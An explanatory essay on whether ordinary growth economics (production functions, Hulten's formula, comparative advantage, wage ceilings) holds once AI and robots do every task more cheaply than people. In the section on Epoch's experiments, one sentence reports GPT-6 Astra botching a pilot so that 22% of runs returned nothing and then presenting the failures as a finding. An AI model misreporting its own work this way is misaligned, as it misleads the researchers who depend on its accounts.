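# Does ordinary economics still hold when AI is smarter, stronger and cheaper than people?

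## What do economists usually conclude about new technology?

Economists who study artificial intelligence draw mainly on growth theory, which explains why people today produce so much more than their ancestors did. Growth theorists built their models around earlier machines, such as looms, engines, electric motors and computers, and drew a few conclusions about how new technology affects incomes, jobs and pay. Many economists now apply those conclusions to AI. But AI differs from earlier machines in a way that matters for the theory, because it may eventually do every kind of work that people do, better and for less money.

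### The standard conclusions

The best-known conclusion is that technology makes people richer on average. The Stanford economist Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that US income per person has grown by roughly 2% a year for 150 years. At that rate, income doubles every 35 years and rises nearly twentyfold over 150 years.

Growth has also been steady. Electricity, semiconductors and the internet all arrived within those 150 years, and none of them changed the long-run rate. A desktop computer now has about 100 million times the computing power of one from the 1970s, yet the US economy still grows at about the same rate. One explanation, from the Conversable Economist blog post *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), is that the country needed all these inventions just to keep growing at 2%. On that view, AI could be the next great invention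 without visibly changing the growth rate.

Economists usually conclude that workers who lose their jobs to machines find other work. Tractors and harvesters displaced most of the American farm workforce, and the descendants of those farmhands work in shops, hospitals and offices. This conclusion is based more on history than on proof. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), a paper on AI in research, summarises a 2019 account by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, in which automation takes tasks away from workers but also raises productivity, and demand for labour rises or falls depending on which effect is larger.

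The labour share, the fraction of national income paid to workers, has stayed roughly constant. Workers have received about two thirds and the owners of capital (machines, buildings, software and computing power) about one third. Nicholas Kaldor identified this pattern in 1957, along with steady growth in output per person, and economists call the two the Kaldor facts. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023), a review of the models economists have applied to advanced AI, reports that the Kaldor facts have held up well across industrialised countries since then.

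Finally, wages follow productivity over the long run. This restates the point about the labour share, because average pay equals the labour share multiplied by output per worker. If the share stays constant, average pay grows exactly as fast as output per worker, and if the share falls, pay lags behind. The formula gives only average pay, not how pay is distributed among workers.

All of this describes about two centuries. Trammell and Korinek note that constant growth looks like a recent anomaly over a longer span, because world economic growth clearly sped up with the Industrial Revolution. The Kaldor facts are a pattern in the data that economists built their models to reproduce.

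### The machinery behind them

The basic tool is the production function, a formula that gives total output Y from the capital K, the labour L and the technology in use. Economists usually assume constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling both machines and workers doubles output. Adding machines without adding workers brings diminishing returns, so doubling only the machines less than doubles output, because there are fewer workers to run each one.

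The production function also determines pay. The marginal product of labour is the extra output from one more worker. In a competitive market, a firm keeps hiring as long as an extra worker adds more than the wage, so the wage equals the marginal product. For the same reason, the price the owner of a machine can charge for its use equals the machine's marginal product.

Unlike labour, capital is something people can make more of. They invest part of each year's output in new machines, while some of the old ones wear out. Suppose they invest a fifth of output and a twentieth of the capital stock wears out each year. Capital then stops growing once it reaches four times annual output, because new investment only replaces what wears out. Diminishing returns ensure that the economy reaches that point. In the standard model, then, saving alone cannot keep incomes rising for ever, and lasting growth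 has to come from better technology.

How badly diminishing returns bite depends on how easily machines can stand in for people. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If wages rise by 1% relative to the cost of machines, firms raise the number of machines per worker by σ percent. Above 1, the two inputs are substitutes. Below 1 they are complements, like drivers and lorries. A common production function with a constant σ is

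Y = Z × [α(BK)^ρ + (1 − α)(AL)^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

Z stands for general technology, B for the productivity of machines, A for the productivity of labour, and α for the weight of capital in production.

### Ten times the machines

In a hypothetical economy, 100 machines and 100 workers make 100 units of output. Workers receive 67 units and the owners of the machines receive 33, so α is one third. The number of machines then increases tenfold, while the workforce and the technology stay the same.

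With σ = 0.5, ρ equals −1, and output becomes 100 / (⅓ × 1/10 + ⅔) = 100 / 0.7, or about 143. With σ = 2, ρ equals ½, and output becomes 100 × (⅓ × √10 + ⅔)², or about 296. The table also includes the borderline case σ = 1, where the shares stay constant.

| | Output | Workers receive | Owners receive | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 67 | 33 | 67% |
| Ten times the machines, σ = 0.5 | 143 | 136 | 7 | 95% |
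| Ten times the machines, σ = 1 | 215 | 144 | 72 | 67% |
| Ten times the machines, σ = 2 | 296 | 115 | 181 | 39% |

When machines and people are complements, most of the extra machines sit idle because there aren't enough people to operate them. Output rises by less than half, and it could not exceed 150 even with an infinite number of machines. Because labour is scarce, workers receive nearly all the income. The return on each machine falls to about a fiftieth of what it was, which is too low for anyone to keep building them.

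When machines and workers are substitutes, output nearly triples and can keep growing without limit as machines are added. Each machine still earns more than half of what it did before, so investment remains worthwhile. Labour's share of income falls from 67% to 39% and would approach zero with still more machines.

Present-day economies look more like the first case. Summarising the estimates, Trammell and Korinek put today's σ at no more than 1. They also explain how the Kaldor facts follow from the formula. If labour is the bottleneck, inventors profit most from technology that makes labour more productive, which raises A. Suppose A grows by 2% a year and people save a constant fraction of income. The effective workforce AL then grows by 2% a year, and capital and output grow at the same rate. Because both inputs grow equally fast, the labour share stays constant whatever the value of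 σ. In the example above, capital grew faster than the effective workforce.

It also left out automation in the everyday sense, because the added machines could do only the same kinds of work as before. Economists study automation with a task model, in which output requires many tasks and either a person or a machine does each one, whichever costs less per unit of work. Suppose a warehouse worker earns $30 an hour and moves 100 boxes in that time, which comes to 30 cents a box. A robot that costs $20 an hour but moves only 50 boxes costs 40 cents a box, so the worker keeps the task. Once the robot can move 80 boxes an hour, it costs 25 cents a box, and the firm switches to it. The worker loses that task, but moving boxes is now cheaper, so customers have money left over, and some of what they spend it on requires people.

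The task model makes the steady labour share look more surprising, because machines have been taking over tasks for 150 years and each takeover shifts income towards capital. In their work on AI and growth, Aghion, Jones and Jones asked how automation could continue while the capital share barely moved for most of the twentieth century. The σ = 0.5 row of the table suggests one answer. When tasks are complements, the tasks that machines do become cheaper, which shrinks their share of spending, while the growing number of such tasks raises it. The capital share stays steady if these two effects are about equal, but the model doesn't guarantee that they will be.

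### Smarter, stronger and cheaper

In lecture slides from February 2026, Jones states the premise as a question: what if machines "can perform every task a human can do, but more cheaply?" He assigns cognitive tasks to AI and physical tasks to AI combined with robots. In these terms, a "smarter" machine is better than people at cognitive tasks, and a "stronger" one is better at physical tasks, which require dexterity as well as force. "Cheaper" means that the machine costs less per unit of work, as in the warehouse. The economy is fully automated if machines do every task at no more than the human cost. In late 2026 it is not, though the three parts of the premise differ greatly in how close they are to being true.

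AI has come furthest on cognitive work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports a score of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems. The model had already helped to solve long-open problems. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, the business-school professor Mollick (2026) judged Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" as good as most experts at most intellectual work that a person can do on a computer. That standard leaves out physical work, dealing with other people and, as he says, most actual jobs.

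The research group Epoch AI tested whether models that score well on tests can also finish real work, by giving them its own staff's tasks and grading the results as it would an employee's. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the best models met 65% of the requirements on average, but a manager would have sent back every output. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models under study so little room to answer that 22% of the runs returned nothing, then presented the failures as a discovery about those models. The researchers did have to drop one task, making basic charts, because AI now usually gets it right the first time, and Epoch has partly automated it. Hong (2026) repeated the exercise in November with newer models, and none met the employee standard (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). So AI is "smarter" than people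 at many well-defined problems, but not at much of the open-ended work that fills a job.

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) looked at five benchmarks and found that the lowest price of reaching a given score fell about 13-fold a year. Scoring 75% on a PhD-level science exam cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025 and 0.04 cents less than 18 months later. The price falls 75-fold a year just after a model first reaches a given score, and about fivefold a year two years later. They call benchmarks an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in the market. One reason, from the Epoch experiment, is that a firm that has to check and repair an answer also pays for that labour, and the price of labour is not falling as fast.

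Robots are still well behind people at handling objects, which most paid physical work involves. The company Physical Intelligence trained robots on household chores such as turning a sock inside out, which alone took about eight hours of demonstrations. The robots succeeded 52% of the time and took four to ten times as long as a person. Robots have caught up in athletics, and one ran 100 metres in 8.86 seconds in Beijing in 2026, faster than any human has. But Understanding AI's *Why humanoid robots won't catch up* (2026) cites that result mainly as a warning against judging robots by their stunts.

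Robots do best where the surroundings never change. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a survey of the field, found that warehouse robots already pick items and unload boxes with over 99% reliability, and that some match human speed. It identifies the main obstacle as transfer, the ability to cope with new objects and places without retraining. There has been progress since the survey appeared in February. By September, the robot maker Figure reported that its humanoids completed 56% of trials in 30 homes they had never been in, compared with 9% for a version trained without the company's data on human behaviour (Salvador, 2026, *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*). Speakers at a Beijing robotics conference put robot AI at least five years behind language models and blamed this partly on a shortage of training data (Yicai Global, 2026, *Embodied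 AI Lags LLMs by at Least Five Years, Experts Say*).

Humanoid robots aren't reliably cheaper than people yet, either. Estimates run from $2 an hour to more than $35, largely because people count different things; the $2 figure leaves out the robot's purchase price. *Does a robot cost $2 or $35 an hour?* (Minevich, 2026) sets out more useful numbers, which the manufacturer Agility Robotics filed with US regulators. Agility expects its next robot to cost about $400,000 over five years. That comes to $40 an hour if the robot works one shift a day and $20 if it works two, compared with $30 for a worker. But JPMorgan estimates that it currently takes about two humanoids to match one person. If that ratio applied to Agility's robot, matching an hour of human work would cost $40 even on two shifts, and the robot would have to run nearly fifteen hours a day, every day of the year, to break even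 with a worker.

### The claim to be tested

Many economists would not be troubled by these figures. Growiec, a professor of economics who worries about AI, says that his colleagues typically assume, without saying so, that AI will always be a normal technology and a tool in people's hands. Their models are also conventional. Coey, in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, says a growth economist of ten years ago would have recognised all the basic parts of a leading recent model of AI and growth.

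On this view, ordinary economic theory is enough for AI unless there is a singularity, in which growth accelerates without limit. "Enough" could mean that the usual formulas still describe the economy, or that the usual conclusions still follow from them. The formulas can hold even when the conclusions don't. In the table above, changing σ from 0.5 to 2 cut the labour share after the machine boom from 95% to 39%, with the same formula and no explosion of growth.

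## Why might ordinary theory be enough for AI?

Economists who think ordinary theory can handle AI argue mainly from history. Machines have been taking over human work since the Industrial Revolution, and even the most important ones took decades to change the economy. Economists also have a simple formula for how much total output rises when some tasks become cheaper, and one of the first people to apply it to AI estimated a very small increase.

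### The latest stage of automation

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones treat AI as the latest form of automation, a process at least 200 years old that runs from the spinning jenny through steam and electricity to computer chips. If they are right, economists can use two centuries of experience to predict what AI will do.

They start from a model that the economist Joseph Zeira published in 1998. Each task takes one unit of labour or, once someone has invented a machine for it, one unit of capital. Total output is then

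Y = Z × K^α × L^(1−α),

where α measures how much of the work machines do. In this model α is also capital's share of income, and income per person grows at g/(1 − α), where g is the growth rate of the general technology Z. The division by 1 − α comes from a feedback. Better technology raises output, people invest part of the extra output in machines, and the machines raise output again. Suppose Z grows by 1.33% a year. Incomes then grow by 2% a year if α is one third, by 2.7% if it is one half, and by 4% if it is two thirds.

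Real economies haven't behaved like this, as the Kaldor facts show. One explanation, from Acemoglu and Restrepo, is that people invent new tasks about as fast as machines take over old ones. Aghion and colleagues instead rely on tasks being complements, which holds down the share of spending that goes to machines.

In one example, machines take over a fixed fraction of the remaining human tasks each year and nothing else improves. The share of tasks done by people shrinks towards zero, yet output settles into steady growth and workers still receive about two thirds of national income. This happens because people move into the work that is left. When machines take over half of the remaining human tasks, twice as many people can work on each task that is left. Labour stays scarce and well paid because the economy can't do without those tasks and only people can do them.

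In Aghion and colleagues' model, the economy approaches full automation and the Kaldor facts still hold, which strongly favors the defenders of ordinary theory. But the result holds only if machines never take the last tasks and automation proceeds at the right pace. Aghion and colleagues assume that pace because they think economists don't yet know enough to derive it.

### Why the gains come late

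Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882, but productivity in US manufacturing didn't surge until after the First World War. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) traces the surge to a new kind of factory designed around electric power. In a later version of the essay, they describe a "productivity pause" of about three decades before the surge.

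The layout of factories helps explain the delay. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the power down to the machines. Many owners first replaced only the engine, using a big electric motor, and gained little. They gained much more by giving each machine its own motor, because they could then arrange the machines in the order of the work, but this often required a new building. The economic historian Paul David called the change "a long-delayed and far from automatic business" (quoted in Rinehart, 2026). The change was not complete until the 1940s.

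Electricity and computers are general-purpose technologies, which change production in most industries and lead to many further inventions. In *General Purpose Technologies*, Jovanovic and Rousseau compared the electrification era in the United States (1894 to 1930) with the computer era (from 1971). Productivity tended to grow more slowly in these two eras than at other times, and both began with a slowdown.

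Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson explained in 2021 why a valuable technology might at first seem to make productivity worse. As *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) summarises their argument, firms must invest heavily in reorganisation and other intangible assets, many of which official statistics initially omit. Suppose a firm's 100 workers make 100 units a year. The firm then takes ten of them off production for a year to redesign its work around AI. Statisticians see 100 workers making 90 units, so measured productivity falls by 10%, although the firm has spent the year building something useful. If the redesign lets the same 100 workers make 120 units the next year, measured productivity rises by a third. Economists call this pattern the productivity J-curve because it looks like a J on a graph.

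AI may be near the bottom of its productivity J-curve. The International Center for Law & Economics' *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets* (February 2026) noted that estimates of AI's effect on the whole economy still came mostly from models, partly because firms take time to reorganise after adopting a technology. It also cited work by Coyle and Poquiz suggesting that national accounts may miss some of the gains, for instance when people write better reports in less time but charge the same price.

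The J-curve concerns the timing of gains and leaves open how large they will be or how long they will last. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) points out that the light bulb raised productivity growth only until everyone had light bulbs, after which output per hour stayed higher but no longer grew faster. The electric dynamo raised growth for longer because it led to a stream of further inventions, and the microscope did so because it made research more productive. If AI resembles the microscope, we can infer little from a slow start about how much it will eventually raise growth.

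### From capability to adoption

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have made the best-known version of this argument. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they call AI a tool that people can and should keep control of, and they expect it to spread slowly, as earlier technologies did. They compare AI to electricity, and by "normal" they don't mean unimportant.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, divide the path from a new AI capability to its economic effects into four stages. Researchers develop the capability, companies build products with it, people learn to use the products, and finally organisations and laws adapt. Each stage has its own limits on how fast it can happen. Air traffic control, for example, still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology although the drawbacks are well known. They therefore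 expect AI's effects to be gradual even if its abilities keep improving quickly, and they say that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about this.

Narayanan and Kapoor also warn against confusing access with use. Hundreds of millions of people could get a new ChatGPT feature almost at once, but nearly a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of users chose one on any given day. The share of American doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion rose only from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024. These figures are old by the standards of AI, and Narayanan and Kapoor noted that the use of thinking models rose sharply once GPT-5 began switching to them automatically. The example therefore also shows that a change in the product can remove an obstacle that had looked like slow human learning.

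In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) restated the argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, the newsletter named after the essay. They said that companies still have to build products, change how they work and deal with regulation before AI can displace many workers. They cited the journalist Derek Thompson, who agreed with them about jobs because economic growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in some occupations that had seemed vulnerable. A day later, the newsletter acknowledged mounting evidence that AI agents can work on certain tasks for very long periods with little or no help. In their view, this doesn't affect the case for slow adoption.

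The argument is convincing for AI that helps people do their jobs. It is weaker for AI that can do every job, because much of what slows adoption is work, such as redesigning workflows, writing software to connect old systems and training staff. If machines could do all of that better and more cheaply than people, adoption would speed up. New firms could also avoid reorganising by building around AI from the start. Laws, political disputes and construction times would still slow adoption, and Narayanan and Kapoor stress that better AI design can't remove such outside obstacles.

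Their case for treating AI as normal covers the coming decades and doesn't extend to an economy that has already reached full automation. Their essay describes a world with far more advanced AI than today's, and when asked what comes after it, they answer "We do not know." They also accept that their thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI learns to improve itself.

### A formula for the gains

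Slow adoption still leaves the size of the gains open. To estimate it, economists often use a theorem that Charles Hulten proved in 1978. Suppose a country spends $100 on all the tasks needed to produce its output, and $5 of that goes on bookkeeping. If new software makes bookkeeping 20% cheaper, the same output costs $99, so the country can produce about 1% more with the same resources. In general,

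gain in TFP ≈ s × k,

where s is the share of all costs that goes on the affected tasks and k is the average saving on them. TFP, or total factor productivity, is the part of output growth that more capital and more labour don't explain.

People will also respond to the lower price, perhaps by ordering more bookkeeping and moving some bookkeepers to other jobs. Hulten showed that these responses add almost nothing to output if the change is small and markets are competitive. Firms have already put workers where they add the most, so moving a few of them makes little difference.

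Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, applied the formula to AI in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* in 2024. He started with an estimate that AI could do or speed up about 20% of the work in the US economy. A study of computer vision had found that machines would be cheaper than people for only 23% of the work they could do. Multiplying the two figures gives 4.6% as the share of all work for which AI would be worth using.

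Acemoglu estimated the savings by averaging the results of experiments in which chatbots helped people with professional writing and customer service. The chatbots cut labour costs by about 27% on average. Labour makes up slightly more than half the cost of the affected tasks, so their total cost falls by about 14%, which is k. The gain in TFP is 4.6% × 14%, or roughly 0.66% over ten years. That is less than 0.1 percentage points a year, too little to notice in the national statistics.

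Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel kept the formula but questioned some of Acemoglu's numbers. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, give Aghion and Bunel's result as about 0.7 percentage points a year, ten times Acemoglu's. Added to 2% growth, that would mean incomes double in 26 years instead of 35. Moderate changes in each number are enough to produce a tenfold gap, without a deep disagreement about AI. For example, the formula would also give about 0.7 points a year if AI could affect 60% of work instead of 20%, if half of that were worth automating instead of 23%, and if automating it saved 40% of labour costs instead of 27%.

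Both estimates are now out of date. Acemoglu's figures came from early chatbots that helped people with their work, and from a study of what computer vision cost at the time. Since then, AI has become far more capable and much cheaper. Cheaper AI is worth using for more tasks and saves more on each, so every number in the calculation has probably risen. It is harder to say by how much, because even the best models still need people to check and correct much of their work.

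Productivity data can't yet show which estimate was closer, because TFP growth often changes by more than a percentage point from one year to the next, enough to hide either effect for several years. The Logic's *Prominent economists and tech leaders say AI's impact must be studied* reported in the summer of 2026 that Acemoglu still expected no large or quick boost to productivity, even though he had signed a joint statement on preparing for AI's economic effects, which hundreds of economists signed (Axios, 2026). In an October exchange collected in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans, 2026), he granted that current models have "impressive capabilities" but suggested that the labs may be creating "distorted intelligence".

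### When AI affects most of the economy

Hulten's formula is an approximation for small changes. To see how far off it can be, suppose that workers and machines can move freely between tasks, and that σ measures how easily one task can replace another. When tasks that make up a share s of costs become cheaper by a fraction k, the cost of producing a given output changes by the factor

[s × (1 − k)^(1−σ) + (1 − s)]^(1/(1−σ)).

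If costs fall by half, the same resources can produce twice as much. The table compares the exact gain in output with Hulten's approximation. Its first row uses Acemoglu's numbers.

| Share of costs affected | Saving on those tasks | Hulten's formula | Exact gain, σ = 0.5 | Exact gain, σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.6% | 14% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0.8% |
| 20% | 50% | 10% | 13% | 20% |
| 50% | 90% | 45% | 131% | 450% |

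The approximation works well for Acemoglu's numbers, and it would also work for most inventions of the past century, because each affected only a small part of the economy at any one time. It fails badly if AI makes half of all work 90% cheaper. People would then move much more labour and capital between tasks, and Hulten's formula ignores that response. The gain would also depend heavily on σ, which isn't in the formula.

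Even the exact figures take the list of tasks that AI can do as given. As AI gets cheaper and more capable, it takes over more tasks, and s grows. The figures also ignore investment. In Zeira's model, with α at one third, people respond to a 0.66% gain in TFP by building more machines, and output eventually rises by about 1%. If α were 0.9, the same gain would raise output by 6.6%. Finally, the formula describes a one-off rise in the level of output. If AI speeds up research, it could raise the growth rate year after year, and s × k leaves out that effect.

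None of this contradicts ordinary theory, since the exact figures and Hulten's approximation come from the same textbook production function. The approximation fails here, but economists have been able to rely on it as a rule of thumb because past technologies changed the economy a little at a time.

### Business as usual or acceleration

Charles Jones's 2026 essay in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* describes a future in which AI speeds up growth and one in which it doesn't. He takes both seriously, and explained the reasoning for each in an earlier talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco.

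In the business-as-usual future, AI is the next great invention that keeps incomes growing by about 2% a year. Jones (2025), in *AI and Economic Growth*, adds that new ideas are getting harder to find, and that AI might keep incomes growing at that rate for another 50 years.

In the accelerating future, AI agents first learn to do most coding, and people use them to design better algorithms and chips, which improve the agents. Companies can then run billions of virtual research assistants that invent medical technologies and improve robots, until AI does most mental work and robots do most physical work. Jones admits that any of these steps might fail, but he can't identify one that must. One reason he takes the idea seriously is that in late 2024 he gave an OpenAI model a mathematical problem that had taken him a couple of hours to solve that morning, and it produced the right answer in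 five minutes.

Jones says that his career studying steady growth biases him towards business as usual, but he expects AI to change the economy profoundly over 25 years, though not necessarily over five. He now regards continued 2% growth as the worst case. Steady growth and accelerating growth both remain possible because people and firms depend on many tasks at once. Jones argues that growth can't accelerate much until machines have taken over the vast majority of the tasks that hold production back. Until then, the economy may look much the same in either case. In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, which include both forces, growth takes a long time to accelerate.

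Readers draw different lessons from his essay. The journal's managing editor cites it on their blog, Conversable Economist, as a reason to expect only modest effects on growth for a decade or two. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that disputes over whether AI will transform society usually depend more on how people read the history of technology than on anything about AI itself. That fits this case well, since we can't tell from a long record of steady growth what happens when machines take over nearly all tasks.

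Jones uses simple calculations to show how much the remaining tasks matter. Software makes up about 2% of US output, so Jones estimates that an infinite supply of it would make the country only about 2% richer. The Conversable Economist reports another of his examples, in which AI replaces all cognitive labour, half of the economy's inputs, and total output rises by just 19%. The standard production function gives this figure if cognitive work becomes unlimited, σ is 0.2 and all other inputs stay fixed. With σ at 0.5, output would double.

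The last condition, that the accountants and programmers whom AI replaces do no other work, matters as much as σ. If they all moved into the work that AI couldn't do, and did it as well as the people already there, twice as many people would be doing that work. Output would then rise by about 138%, even with σ at 0.2.

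## If machines do everything better, is there still work for people?

In that last example, the displaced accountants and programmers could move into work that AI couldn't do. If machines do everything better, no such work is left. Most economists would still expect people to find jobs, because of a principle that David Ricardo used two centuries ago to explain trade between countries. A country that is worse than its neighbour at making everything can still sell its neighbour whatever it is least bad at making, which economists call its comparative advantage.

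### Who should pick the berries?

The Harvard labour economist Richard Freeman applied the principle to robots in a 2016 article for *Harvard Magazine*. In his example, a robot is twice as good as a person at driving but only 1.5 times as good at picking blueberries. Suppose the person can make 10 deliveries or pick 10 baskets in a day, so the robot can make 20 deliveries or pick 15 baskets. A town has one robot and one person and wants 10 baskets a day.

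| | Baskets | Robot's deliveries | Person's deliveries | Total deliveries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot picks the berries | 10 | 6.7 | 10 | 16.7 |
| Person picks the berries | 10 | 20 | 0 | 20 |

The town gets the same berries either way, but it gets more deliveries if the person picks. The robot could make 1⅓ deliveries in the time it takes to pick a basket, while the person could make only one in the time they take. The town therefore gives up fewer deliveries per basket when the person picks, even though the person is slower. Both sides can gain if the robot's owner gives the person between 1 and 1⅓ deliveries for each basket. The person then gets at least as many deliveries as they could have made themselves.

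Which job the person should do depends only on the ratio between the two skills. If the robot were 2,000 times as good at driving and 1,500 times as good at picking, the person should still pick. But the town would gain only about three deliveries out of 20,000 by using the person this way, so even slight trouble in dealing with the person could wipe out the gain.

### The ceiling on pay

Freeman warned in the same article that comparative advantage doesn't guarantee good wages. Suppose a farmer can rent as many robots as they like for $1 an hour. A robot picks as much in an hour as a person picks in an hour and a half, so an hour's worth of human picking costs the farmer $1 / 1.5, or about 67 cents, if a robot does it. No farmer will pay a person more than that. The same sum for driving gives 50 cents. The person therefore picks berries, just as the principle predicts, for at most 67 cents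 an hour. In general,

highest wage = r / m,

where r is the hourly cost of the machine and m is how many times as much work it does in an hour as a person.

The ceiling is still high for most physical work. It is $40 an hour on the earlier figures for Agility's humanoids working two shifts, which is more than a worker costs. The ceiling starts to matter once it drops below what people already earn.

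In his lecture *The economics of transformative AI*, Korinek argues that competition will push the wage for any job a machine can do towards the machine's cost. He expects pay to fall much more than the number of jobs in the long run, because most adults who can work already do and will keep looking for work. That assumes wages are free to fall. If the minimum wage is above 67 cents, the farmer can't hire the picker, who ends up unemployed rather than poorly paid.

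Economists can therefore be right that people will still have jobs without reassuring them about pay. *Why I'm Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage*, a reply to a more optimistic essay by David Oks, points out that people could keep a comparative advantage in a few remaining tasks but earn a fraction of today's wages.

A wage of 67 cents isn't necessarily a disaster, because robots would also make many things cheaper. If robot time were the only cost of production, an hour's pay would buy all the berries the person picked in that hour, or a third more driving than they could do themselves. They would be no worse off than if they had worked alone. But food and housing also take land and energy, which robots would use too.

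### What sets the price of a machine's time

The $1 rental price was an assumption, and the economics blogger Noah Smith thinks the real price could be much higher. In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024), Smith accepts that AI may one day be better than people at everything. He argues that people could still have well-paid jobs because computing power will always be limited, and its owners will use it where it earns the most.

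In his example, a certain amount of computing power can provide a medical appointment worth $1,000, while a human doctor's appointment is worth $200. The same computing power could do $2,000 worth of electrical engineering. Using it to see the patient would give up $1,000, so the AI does the engineering and the human doctor sees the patient. Pascual Restrepo, an economist at Yale, similarly suggests in a passage quoted by Fortune (2026) that people might reserve computing power for problems such as fusion energy or defence against asteroids, which would leave "large parts of the labor market unchanged."

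Smith's example depends on computing power staying scarce. If companies can supply more of it for $50 a unit, they will keep building as long as a unit earns more than that. The added units will go to less and less valuable engineering, until the price falls to about $50. A patient can then pay $50 for an appointment worth $1,000 and come out $950 ahead. The human doctor can't match that even by working for nothing. A berry picker can make up for being slow by charging less, but several mediocre diagnoses don't add up to a good one. The doctor would have to look for work where, as in berry picking, charging less can make up for being less productive.

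So human work stays valuable if people can't keep making more machines at a steady or falling cost, because the machines' time then becomes expensive. If they can, the ceiling on wages falls along with the cost of the machines, no matter how much valuable work there is for the machines to do.

Smith replies that as AI becomes more abundant, society gets richer and wants more of it, so the value of its best uses keeps rising. But the price doesn't have to rise too. Demand for computing has grown enormously for decades while its price has fallen, because manufacturers kept increasing the supply. Smith also cites Rock's law, a rule of thumb that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years, as evidence that computing power is hard to expand. Factories have become more expensive, but their output has improved so much that each calculation costs far less than it used to.

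Computing power may still be scarce for some time. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, puts the capacity of all the world's computers at about 10²¹ operations a second and that of one human brain at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸. On those figures, capacity would have to grow at least 80,000-fold to match the brains of eight billion people. This comparison is rough because AI may need far more or far less computing than a brain to do the same job. Restrepo expects computing power to keep growing without any obvious limit in the near term. In his model, no one earns more than the cost of the computing needed to replace them.

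He also corrects a common misreading of Ricardo, that comparative advantage requires each side to stick to its own task. A large enough country makes both goods and sets their relative price. In Freeman's example, if robots were plentiful, some would drive and others would pick berries alongside people, which would hold the pickers' pay to 67 cents.

In *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, Newman replied to Smith that the theory relies on simplifications that no longer hold once AI is strong enough. An important one is that hiring people costs nothing beyond their wages. If the farmer spends 70 cents an hour training, insuring and checking a picker whose work is worth 67 cents, the farmer loses money even when the picker works for free.

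When Smith republished the essay in 2026, he stressed that he had called good jobs possible, not certain. He wrote that they depend on limits on AI that don't also apply to people, and he now favours some legal restriction on the land and energy that data centres can use. That makes his position easier to defend, but it also means people's wages might depend on a political decision to keep machines scarce.

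### Freeman's laws of robo-economics

Freeman expects machines to become cheaper and more capable, and in *Ownership When AI/Robots Do More of the Work* (2018) he set out three "laws of robo-economics":

1. Robots will become better substitutes for people over time.
2. Technology will make these substitutes cheaper, which will drive down wages wherever robots compete with people.
3. The effect on incomes will depend on who owns the robots.

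Better robots raise m and cheaper ones lower r, and both changes lower the ceiling on what anyone will pay a person. Pay can also fall in other jobs. A driver who loses work to a robot may start picking berries, which lowers the pay of existing pickers. New kinds of work might help, as they have in the past, but Freeman points out that firms have the most to gain from automating the new jobs that pay well.

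Industrial robots have become cheaper, as the second law predicts. Freeman cites an estimate that their price halved between 1990 and 2005, and fell by about four fifths after allowing for better quality. The evidence on wages is mixed. Acemoglu and Restrepo found that across local labour markets in the United States between 1993 and 2007, one more robot per thousand workers was associated with wages 0.25 to 0.5% lower. A study of 17 countries by Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels found higher wages in industries that added more robots, and no effect on total employment. We can't infer much from either result about machines that can do everything, because these robots mostly did routine factory work and left plenty for people to do.

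Freeman's laws are predictions, and the first is crucial. In *Who owns the robots rules the world*, Freeman describes a 1965 model by the economist Herbert Simon, in which workers gain from new technology as long as labour is harder to expand than capital. That condition has held since the Industrial Revolution, because people could build machines much faster than the population grew. It no longer holds if a robot can fully replace a worker. As Freeman says in the 2018 paper, such a robot adds to the supply of labour as another worker would, and so lowers wages.

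The third law follows from a thought experiment about a robot that can do your job and earn your salary. If you own it, you keep your income and have your time to yourself. If someone else owns it, they get your salary and you have to look for worse-paid work. The technology and the total output are the same in both cases.

### Horses and the cost of living

People who doubt that comparative advantage will protect workers often bring up horses. Horses were relatively good at pulling things, but motor vehicles still replaced them. Smith argues that the problem was the cost of keeping horses. Feed was getting cheaper, but horses also needed stables on expensive city land and people to look after them. Once motor vehicles arrived, owners could put that land and labour to better use.

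Suppose a horse cost $2 a day to keep and a truck could do its work for $1.50. The horse's work was still worth $1.50 a day, so its "wage" was positive, but its owner lost 50 cents a day by keeping it. Keeping the horse would have made sense only if it could do some other task worth at least $2 a day.

The same arithmetic applies to people. Fifty hours of berry picking at 67 cents an hour comes to $33.50 a week. Suppose a week's food and housing takes $10 of robot time and $40 of land and energy. The picker has a job but is still $16.50 short. Cheaper robots could make this worse, because they would lower the picker's wage while robot owners bid up the price of land and energy.

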